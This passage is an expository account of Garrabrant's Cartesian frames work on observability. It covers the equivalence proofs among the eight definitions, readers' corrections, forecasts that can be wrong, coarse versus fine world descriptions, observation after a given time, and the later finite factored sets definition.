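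In the four-row umbrella frame, internalizing the weather produces one environment and eight options, each pairing a kind of weather with a policy. Half of the options are duplicates. Removing them leaves a single column with the entries ur, nr, us and ns, so the agent picks the world outright. Externalizing the weather then sorts these four options into {ur, nr} and {us, ns}. The new agent picks one world from each group, which gives it four options, and the environment picks the group, so the result is the four-row frame again.

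Garrabrant explained that an agent in control of the answer can make its other choices depend on it in any way, and that this dependence remains when the agent loses control. The agent must be given control first. One reader conjectured that externalizing alone was enough to make V observable, and Garrabrant replied with the two-row umbrella frame as a counterexample. Both of the agent's options in that frame lead to the same weather in every column, so they form one group, and externalizing the weather changes nothing and leaves the agent unable to observe rain.

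### What the recipes produce when observation fails

Shah found a common pattern in the constructive definitions. They take the agent apart in a way that should work only if the environment fully controls the answer, then put it back together in a way that adds every conditional policy. An agent that already had all these policies is left unchanged.

The two-row agent cannot observe {Rain, Sun}, because all three recipes turn its frame into the four-row frame, whose agent has seen the weather, and the two frames aren't equivalent. Assuming rain gives the rain agent and assuming sun gives the sun agent, and their product is the four-row frame. The multiplicative recipe gives the same rain member and sun member as it did for the four-row frame, since the two frames have the same image and the same choices within each column. The tensor of these members is again the four-row frame. Internalizing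 the weather gives the agent the four pairs of weather and option, with the results ur, us, nr and ns, and externalizing it then produces the four-row frame.

When a frame fails the test, the recipes can produce different frames. For the agent that picks the world outright, the only column contains both rainy and sunny worlds, so assuming either kind of weather deletes it. The assuming and multiplicative recipes then both produce ⊤, the frame with no environments, while internalizing and externalizing produce the four-row frame. Neither result is equivalent to the original frame, so the weather is not observable under any of these recipes.

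### How the proofs connect

Garrabrant did not prove each definition equivalent to each of the others. Eleven implications are enough to lead from any definition to any other:

| From | To | Key idea |
|---|---|---|
| subsets | conditional policies | build the option one part at a time |
| conditional policies | subsets | assign a₀ to one part and a₁ to all the others |
| conditional policies | assuming | sort the columns by answer, then combine one option per answer |
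| assuming | additive | Assume_Sᵢ(C) has its image in Sᵢ |
| additive | subsets | multiply together all the frames but one, which leaves a two-part split |
| assuming | constructive multiplicative | show that every environment of the team belongs to a single answer |
| constructive multiplicative | multiplicative | the added columns are constant, so each member is powerless there |
| multiplicative | subsets | exchange the option of a member that has no influence |
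| additive | constructive internalizing-externalizing | turn the product into a sum and back |
| constructive internalizing-externalizing | internalizing-externalizing | take D to be C |
| internalizing-externalizing | additive | group the options by the answer they bring about |

The step from subsets to conditional policies is an induction on the number of parts. Suppose the parts are rain, sun and snow, with an instruction for each. The proof first merges rain and sun into one part. By the induction hypothesis, the agent has an option that follows the snow instruction when it snows and the sun instruction otherwise. Since rain is observable, the agent also has an option that follows the rain instruction when it rains and otherwise acts like the first option, so it follows all three instructions. The step from conditional policies to assuming is the two-part product proof of 29 October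 with longer lists of options.

To go from the multiplicative definition back to subsets, we can show that S₁ is observable by treating the members for all the other answers as one agent. This agent is powerless in S₁ because tensors preserve powerlessness. Let (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) be two options of the whole team, where the first entry belongs to the member for S₁ and the second to the combined agent. The policy "if S₁, do the first; otherwise, do the second" is the mixed option (a₁, b₂). If the resulting world is in S₁, the combined agent has no influence, so (a₁, b₁) would have led to the same world. If it is outside S₁, the member for S₁ has no influence, so (a₂, b₂) would have led to the same world.

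The internalizing-externalizing proofs use the difference between sums and products. In C₁ & … & Cₙ, the environment picks the game, and the game determines the answer. Internalizing V gives that choice to the agent, so the result is equivalent to the sum C₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Cₙ. Externalizing V returns the choice to the environment and restores the product. Conversely, each option of an internalized frame determines the answer by itself, so we can group the options by answer, and externalizing makes these groups the factors of a product.

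### Why the team proof is the hardest

The step from assuming to the constructive multiplicative definition took Garrabrant much longer than the rest. With two answers, let D₁ and D₂ be the frames that result from assuming S₁ and S₂, and let R₁ and R₂ be their images. The proof has to show that

(D₁ & 1_R₂) ⊗ (D₂ & 1_R₁) ≃ D₁ & D₂

When there are more answers, there is also a set R₃ of worlds that neither member influences, and the induction includes it as extra constant columns.

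If the tensor distributed over the product, we could multiply out the brackets into four terms. Teaming an agent with a bystander who is promised S is the same as assuming S for that agent, so 1_S ⊗ D ≅ Assume_S(D). Two of the terms, D₁ ⊗ 1_R₁ and 1_R₂ ⊗ D₂, would therefore be D₁ and D₂. The other two would join agents with contradictory promises, so each would be equivalent to ⊤ and drop out.

The tensor distributes over sums but not always over products. In (C ⊗ D₀) & (C ⊗ D₁), the environment picks one game for the whole team. In C ⊗ (D₀ & D₁), an environment includes a function from C's options to the columns of D₀ & D₁. This function may send one option to a column of D₀ and another to a column of D₁, so C's choice can determine which game its partner plays.

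Garrabrant had to show that this can't happen here. Suppose one pair of options leads to a world in R₁ in some environment of the team. In the matrix of the member for S₂, worlds in R₁ appear only in constant columns, so that member can't change the outcome. In the matrix of the member for S₁, these worlds appear only in the columns of D₁, where every entry is in R₁, so that member can't move the world out of R₁. The world therefore stays in R₁ whatever the two members do. Each environment of the team belongs to one answer and corresponds to an ordinary column of D₁ or D₂.

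Garrabrant mentioned an interesting relationship between observability and the cases where the tensor does distribute over the product, but did not explain it. One such link follows from facts already given. The product 1_S & 1_(W∖S) is the bystander frame 1_W, and tensoring with 1_W changes nothing, so C ⊗ (1_S & 1_(W∖S)) is C. Distributing the tensor gives (C ⊗ 1_S) & (C ⊗ 1_(W∖S)), which is Assume_S(C) & Assume_(W∖S)(C). By the assuming definition, this frame is equivalent to C exactly when C's agent can observe S. Distribution therefore fails for the two-row umbrella frame.

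### Gaps in the proofs and their repair

Readers who checked the post found several mistakes, mostly in the team proof. Garrabrant had written that Assume_(S₁∪S₂)(C) is isomorphic to D₁ & D₂, meaning that their matrices match without any duplicates being deleted. A commenter pointed out that the two frames have different numbers of options, just as the umbrella frame has 4 and its product split has 16. Garrabrant weakened the claim to equivalence, and the commenter, with help from Rohin Shah, proved that the equivalence holds whenever S₁ and S₂ are disjoint and observable.

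Another error concerned the function h, which picks a column for the member for S₁. The proof has to show that h picks the same column for every option of the other member. The original text treated this column as constant, which is true only of the columns the member can't influence. The repair, for which the commenter also thanked Shah, first replaces D₁ and D₂ with their biextensional collapses. This is harmless because the result only has to hold up to equivalence. Any two columns that h picks have the same entry in every row, so they must be the same column once the collapse has removed duplicates.

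In the internalizing-externalizing proof, Garrabrant had overlooked that some answers may never occur in the frame, such as snow in the umbrella example. When an answer is missing, grouping the options yields too few factors. The commenter suggested using ⊤ as the factor for each missing answer, which works because ⊤ has an empty image and leaves a product unchanged. Garrabrant also rewrote an argument to start from the additive definition instead of the assuming one, and added the condition that W is nonempty. Without that condition, the conditional policies definition would require an option even when the agent has none.

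The null frame, which has no options and no environments, is a counterexample to the equivalence. Its agent can observe every partition by the assuming definition, because assuming any event leaves null unchanged and null & null is null. In the constructive multiplicative recipe for a partition with two parts, T₁ and T₂ are empty because the image of null is empty, so each 1_Tᵢ is ⊤. Each member is then null & ⊤, which is null, so the recipe yields null ⊗ null. An environment of this frame is a morphism whose two functions both go from the empty set to the empty set. There is exactly one such function, and the morphism condition holds trivially because there are no options to check. So null ⊗ null has no options and one environment, and is not equivalent to null.

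The nonconstructive version still holds, since null ≃ null ⊗ 1_W and both agents are powerless everywhere. The commenter confirmed that an exception for A = ∅, like the one in the internalizing-externalizing definitions, fixes the constructive version. DeepMind later published a formalization of the sequence in HOL, a theorem prover that checks each step of a proof mechanically.

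## After the eight definitions: imperfect observation, levels of description and time

All eight definitions require perfect information, so an agent whose information is wrong once in a thousand cases satisfies none of them. Garrabrant thought the additive and multiplicative definitions differ in how well they extend to such an agent.

The additive definition goes with an updateful view, in which an agent that observes rain treats the sunny worlds as nonexistent. The multiplicative definition goes with an updateless view, in which the agent becomes the version of itself that affects only rainy worlds. The sunny worlds still exist, and another member of the team decides what happens in them. The members of this team are subagents of the original agent in Garrabrant's technical sense, unlike the smaller agents of the additive definition.

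The equivalence proof shows that the additive and multiplicative views agree when observation is exact. Garrabrant expected them to diverge when observation is only approximate, and for this reason he preferred the multiplicative definition, although it is more complicated. Under that definition, it makes sense to speak of a subagent that has a very small effect on worlds where it does not make its observation. The additive definition instead relies on a promise, such as a promise of rain, that is false on a sunny day.

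### A forecast that can be wrong

Garrabrant gave no example of approximate observation, but the umbrella agent can supply one. Suppose it has no window and relies on a forecast of rain or sun that is sometimes wrong. Let the worlds also record whether the forecast was right, with a stroke for the worlds in which it was wrong:

| | rain, forecast right | rain, forecast wrong | sun, forecast right | sun, forecast wrong |
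|---|---|---|---|---|
| always carry | ur | ur′ | us | us′ |
| never carry | nr | nr′ | ns | ns′ |
| follow the forecast | ur | nr′ | ns | us′ |
| invert the forecast | nr | ur′ | us | ns′ |

Rain is now the event {ur, nr, ur′, nr′}. To observe it, the agent would need an option of carrying the umbrella in both rain columns and leaving it at home in both sun columns. No row has this pattern, so rain is not observable, however rare the errors are.

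The agent still splits into two subagents, because each row combines a decision about what to do if the forecast is rain with a decision about what to do if it is sun. "Follow the forecast", for example, means carrying the umbrella if the forecast is rain and leaving it at home if the forecast is sun. The subagent for rain forecasts makes a difference on rainy days when the forecast is right and on sunny days when it is wrong. The subagent for sun forecasts makes a difference in the other two columns. Their tensor is the original frame. The rain subagent therefore affects what happens on sunny days only when the forecast is wrong, and the same is true of the sun subagent on rainy days. This is the kind of small effect Garrabrant had in mind.

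The additive recipe gives a much worse approximation. If we assume rain, two columns remain, and the four options still produce four different rows. The same holds if we assume sun. The product of the two pieces therefore has 16 options, one for every way of assigning "carry" or "leave" to the four columns. Its agent knows both the weather and whether the forecast is right, even if the forecast almost never fails.

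However, an updateful agent can handle this case by updating on the forecast instead of the weather. "The forecast is rain" is the event {ur, nr, us′, ns′}, and the agent can observe it exactly. The updateless view has an advantage only if we want to keep describing a rain forecast as an observation of rain, or if the worlds don't include the forecast. With only the original four worlds, no event corresponds to a forecast of rain, and the agent can observe only ∅ and W, though it still divides into the same two subagents.

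A frame also contains no probabilities, so the theory cannot express how small a "very small effect" is. The matrix above is the same whether the forecast fails one day in a thousand or nine days in ten, and in the second case the subagent for rain forecasts decides what happens on most sunny days. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild left adding a probability measure over environments to future work. With such a measure, it would be easy to state that if the forecast fails on 1% of sunny days, the rain subagent's choice matters on 1% of them.

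### Coarse and fine descriptions

Observation can also fail because the worlds are described in too much detail. In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a post of 30 October 2020, Garrabrant described an AI that receives a number and must say whether it is prime. Working out the answer uses a lot of energy and heats the machine. The AI can also answer without thinking and stay cool, or waste energy and then give a fixed answer. Three letters label each world: P or N for a prime or nonprime number, A or I for an accurate or inaccurate answer, and H or C for a hot or cold machine.

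| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| compute, answer correctly | PAH | NAH |
| compute, answer incorrectly | PIH | NIH |
| say "prime" without thinking | PAC | NIC |
| say "not prime" without thinking | PIC | NAC |
| waste energy, say "prime" | PAH | NIH |
| waste energy, say "not prime" | PIH | NAH |

The AI cannot observe whether the number is prime, because no row implements the policy "if it is prime, say 'prime' without thinking; otherwise, say 'not prime' without thinking". Such a row would have to yield PAC in the first column and NAC in the second, which means always answering correctly with a cold machine.

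Now delete the third letter from every world. The last two rows become duplicates of the two above them, and four distinct rows remain:

| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| answer correctly | PA | NA |
| answer incorrectly | PI | NI |
| say "prime" | PA | NI |
| say "not prime" | PI | NA |

This has the same pattern as the four-row umbrella frame, and primality is observable. The same machine can therefore observe a fact in one description of the world but not in a more detailed one.

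In general, a function p from W to a set V of coarser worlds turns a frame over W into a frame over V by replacing each entry w with p(w). Suppose an event in V corresponds exactly to an event in W, as primality does here. If the agent can observe the event in the finer description, it can also observe it in the coarser one, because an option that carries out a conditional policy still does so after the replacement. The converse fails because the replacement can erase the differences that prevented an option from matching the policy. By contrast, the agent controls the event in one description exactly when it controls it in the other.

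Garrabrant accepted this dependence on detail as a natural consequence of a definition based only on whether options lead to the same worlds. An agent that checks a fact differs internally from one that acts without checking, and a coarse description leaves out that difference. A sufficiently detailed description includes it, and so may rule out most ordinary cases of observation. If the worlds of the umbrella example recorded whether the agent had looked out of the window, "carry only if it rains" would lead to a different world from "always carry" without looking, even when it rained, and rain would no longer be observable.

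Detail is harmful here only because the AI can answer with little computation. Without the two options that keep the machine cool, primality is observable even in the fine description, since the remaining four rows contain every combination of hot outcomes. Too little detail causes a different problem, as in the ultimatum game when worlds consist only of payoffs.

### Observation after a given time

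An agent that acts more than once may be able to use a fact for its later choices but not for its earlier ones. Garrabrant took this up on 11 November 2020, in the last post of the sequence. Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number together. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third, and each can see the digits already chosen. The worlds are the eight possible numbers. Yosef's frame has eight options, and its four columns are the ways Zoe can respond to the first digit:

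| Yosef's first digit and rule for the third | Zoe picks 0 | Zoe picks 1 | Zoe copies the first | Zoe reverses the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy the second | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then reverse the second | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
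| 1, then copy the second | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1, then reverse the second | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef can't observe the second digit in this frame. If Zoe copies the first digit, the second digit depends on what Yosef does, so the third column contains worlds with each value of the second digit. Yet Yosef clearly uses the second digit when choosing the third digit.

Garrabrant's solution was to represent a time by a partition T of W, in which two world histories belong to the same part if they agree up to that time. He then defined:

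V is observable in C after time T if V is observable in External_T(C)

Externalizing T assigns everything settled by that time to the environment and leaves the agent only the later choices. If T is the partition by first digit, Yosef's options form two groups of four, one for each first digit. Each of the new agent's options consists of one option from each group, so there are 4 × 4 = 16. After we delete duplicates, the environment has four columns, one for each pair of first and second digits. The 16 options are all the ways of choosing a third digit for each pair, so the agent can observe the second digit.

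Yosef has more options after losing control of the first digit because the environment can now pick either value, so plans that differ for only one value can lead to different worlds. The original Yosef could already make the third digit depend on the first, but each of his options fixed the first digit, so his plan for the other value made no difference.

If we continue until the whole number is settled, the numbers of controllable and observable events change as follows:

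| Yosef's frame | Controllable events | Observable events |
|---|---|---|
| at the start | 162 | 2 |
| after the first digit | 16 | 16 |
| after the second digit | 16 | 16 |
| after the third digit | 0 | 256 |

The second and third rows agree because Yosef makes no choice between those times. They also show that something can be observable after time T without having been seen by then. After the first digit, Zoe has not yet picked the second, but Yosef's remaining choice can depend on it. At the end Yosef has no choices left, like the powerless bystander in October.

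Garrabrant proved that, in general, the agent never gains a controllable event or loses an observable one as T becomes finer. Control cannot grow because the later agent is one member of a team that makes up the earlier agent, and the team can ensure anything that this member can ensure regardless of what the others do.

The proof for observation builds the later agent's conditional policies from the earlier agent's. Suppose the earlier agent can observe S. For any two options of the later agent, and for each way the extra history might go, the earlier agent has two matching options. It also has a conditional option that follows the first in S and the second elsewhere. In every environment, this conditional option gives the same result as one of the two matching options, so it doesn't alter the history that the environment has just settled. Combining these results for all the histories gives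 the later agent its conditional option.

Garrabrant suggested that one could also look for time without specifying it in advance, by considering all pairs of partitions U and V for which the agent has a subagent that could choose U while observing V. The more detailed the subagent's observation has to be, the less it may be able to choose, and he thought the boundary between possible and impossible pairs looked a lot like time.

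### A weaker notion of observation

In reply to a reader, Garrabrant also mentioned a more permissive definition that uses externalizing. Under this definition, an agent observes S if S is observable after we externalize the partition {S, W∖S}. He thought this weaker notion might fit philosophical intuition better.

The weaker notion removes two of the original definition's oddities. The agent that picks the world itself can now observe the weather, because externalizing the weather gives it the four-row umbrella frame. The four-row agent can also observe whether it carries an umbrella. Its options differ in when it carries one, so externalizing that fact leaves only one option and makes the agent a bystander. An agent can therefore observe what it controls under the weaker notion, which a theorem rules out for the original definition. Some agents still fail to meet the weaker notion, such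 as the two-row agent, which can't observe rain.

### Whether time and detail are the same problem

Coarsening the worlds and moving to a later time both make more facts observable, and Garrabrant suspected that one definition might cover both. In February 2021 a commenter argued against this using the prime-number frame. The commenter replaced C with H in every world instead of deleting the temperature. The resulting frame has the same structure as the coarse one, and primality is observable in it, but its image contains only the four hot worlds. The original frame's image contains all eight worlds, and externalizing never changes a frame's image, so no choice of partition can turn the original frame into the new one.

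This proves that externalizing cannot reproduce the coarse frame, although some broader operation might include both. The example also suggests why they differ. If we externalize the temperature, the AI has to prepare one hot option and one cold option, which gives it 4 × 2 = 8 options. Primality remains unobservable, because full observation would require 16. An AI that already has to stay cool can't find out whether the number is prime, but if we ignore the temperature, it can find out with no recorded downside.

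### Open questions from 2020

Garrabrant proposed extending observation to infinite partitions, and perhaps to sigma-algebras, the collections of events used in probability theory. He returned to his earlier idea of an agent that can tell two events apart without observing everything else. He also proposed requiring only some conditional policies, such as continuous ones.

The last proposal could bring in game theory, where two players might each choose a probabilistic strategy while knowing the other's. Arbitrary policies can lead to a contradiction, for example if one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to differ. Restricting policies to suitable continuous functions guarantees at least one consistent outcome.

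Garrabrant considered logical uncertainty a major open problem. This is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. A frame is defined over a set of possible worlds, most of which never happen. Including those worlds is harmless in the prime-number example if the AI might receive different numbers. But if the AI receives one fixed number and hasn't worked out whether it is prime, one of the two columns describes something mathematically impossible.

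### Observation in finite factored sets

When Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild presented the theory to philosophers in September 2021, they kept coarse worlds and subagents but left out observables. Garrabrant had by then moved to another framework. In the ninth episode of the podcast AXRP, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), he explained that anyone using a frame has to assume that the agent's option and the environment can vary independently. He wanted to derive that independence from something more basic.

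His replacement was the finite factored set, a finite set Z with several partitions, called factors, such that picking one part from each factor always singles out exactly one element of Z. The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines which part of the partition an element belongs to. Two partitions are orthogonal, written ⊥, if their histories share no factors. A factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame that doesn't specify which factor is the agent.

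*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), whose treatment of observation Garrabrant also posted online in August 2021, contains a new definition. Let the partition A represent the agent's options, and let the partition W represent what the agent cares about. For an event S other than ∅ and Z, A observes S with respect to W if

1. A ⊥ {S, Z∖S}
2. A ⊥ W given Z∖S

The agent's choice must have no effect on whether S happens, and if S doesn't happen, the choice must have no effect on anything the agent cares about. The agent can then safely assume S when it chooses, whether or not S is true.

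The definition is close to the updateless one. In the umbrella example, the three factors are the weather, the agent's choice for rain and its choice for sun. The choice for rain observes rain because it doesn't affect the weather and, when it is sunny, doesn't affect the outcome. To observe a whole partition, the agent must be orthogonal to it and must divide into subagents, one for each part, that satisfy the second condition for their own parts. The umbrella agent divides this way into its choices for rain and sun.

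Two thought experiments show how each condition can fail. In Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor decides whether to fill a see-through box based on what it expects the agent to do if the box is full. The agent sees the contents but does not observe them in Garrabrant's sense, because its choice affects them. In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent a prize only if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails can't observe the coin in this sense, because its decision also affects what happens on heads.

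The new definition also makes the level of description explicit. A coarser W makes the second condition easier to satisfy, so an agent may observe an event with respect to the things it cares about even if its choice also affects other things. In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant said that the definition applies to partitions that nobody would think of as agents. He found this useful because it avoids first having to decide what counts as an agent, but he also said he was more confused than before about how to define agents.

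Faulty observation still fails the test because the umbrella agent's choice for a rain forecast affects some sunny days, which violates the second condition for rain. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* suggests that an agent could assume orthogonality to simplify a decision. An agent that sees a coin land heads might assume that its decision has no effect on the worlds where the coin landed tails, even if this is only approximately true. The umbrella agent could likewise ignore sunny days when it hears a forecast of rain. However, the proposal includes no measure of how often the forecast may fail before this becomes a mistake.
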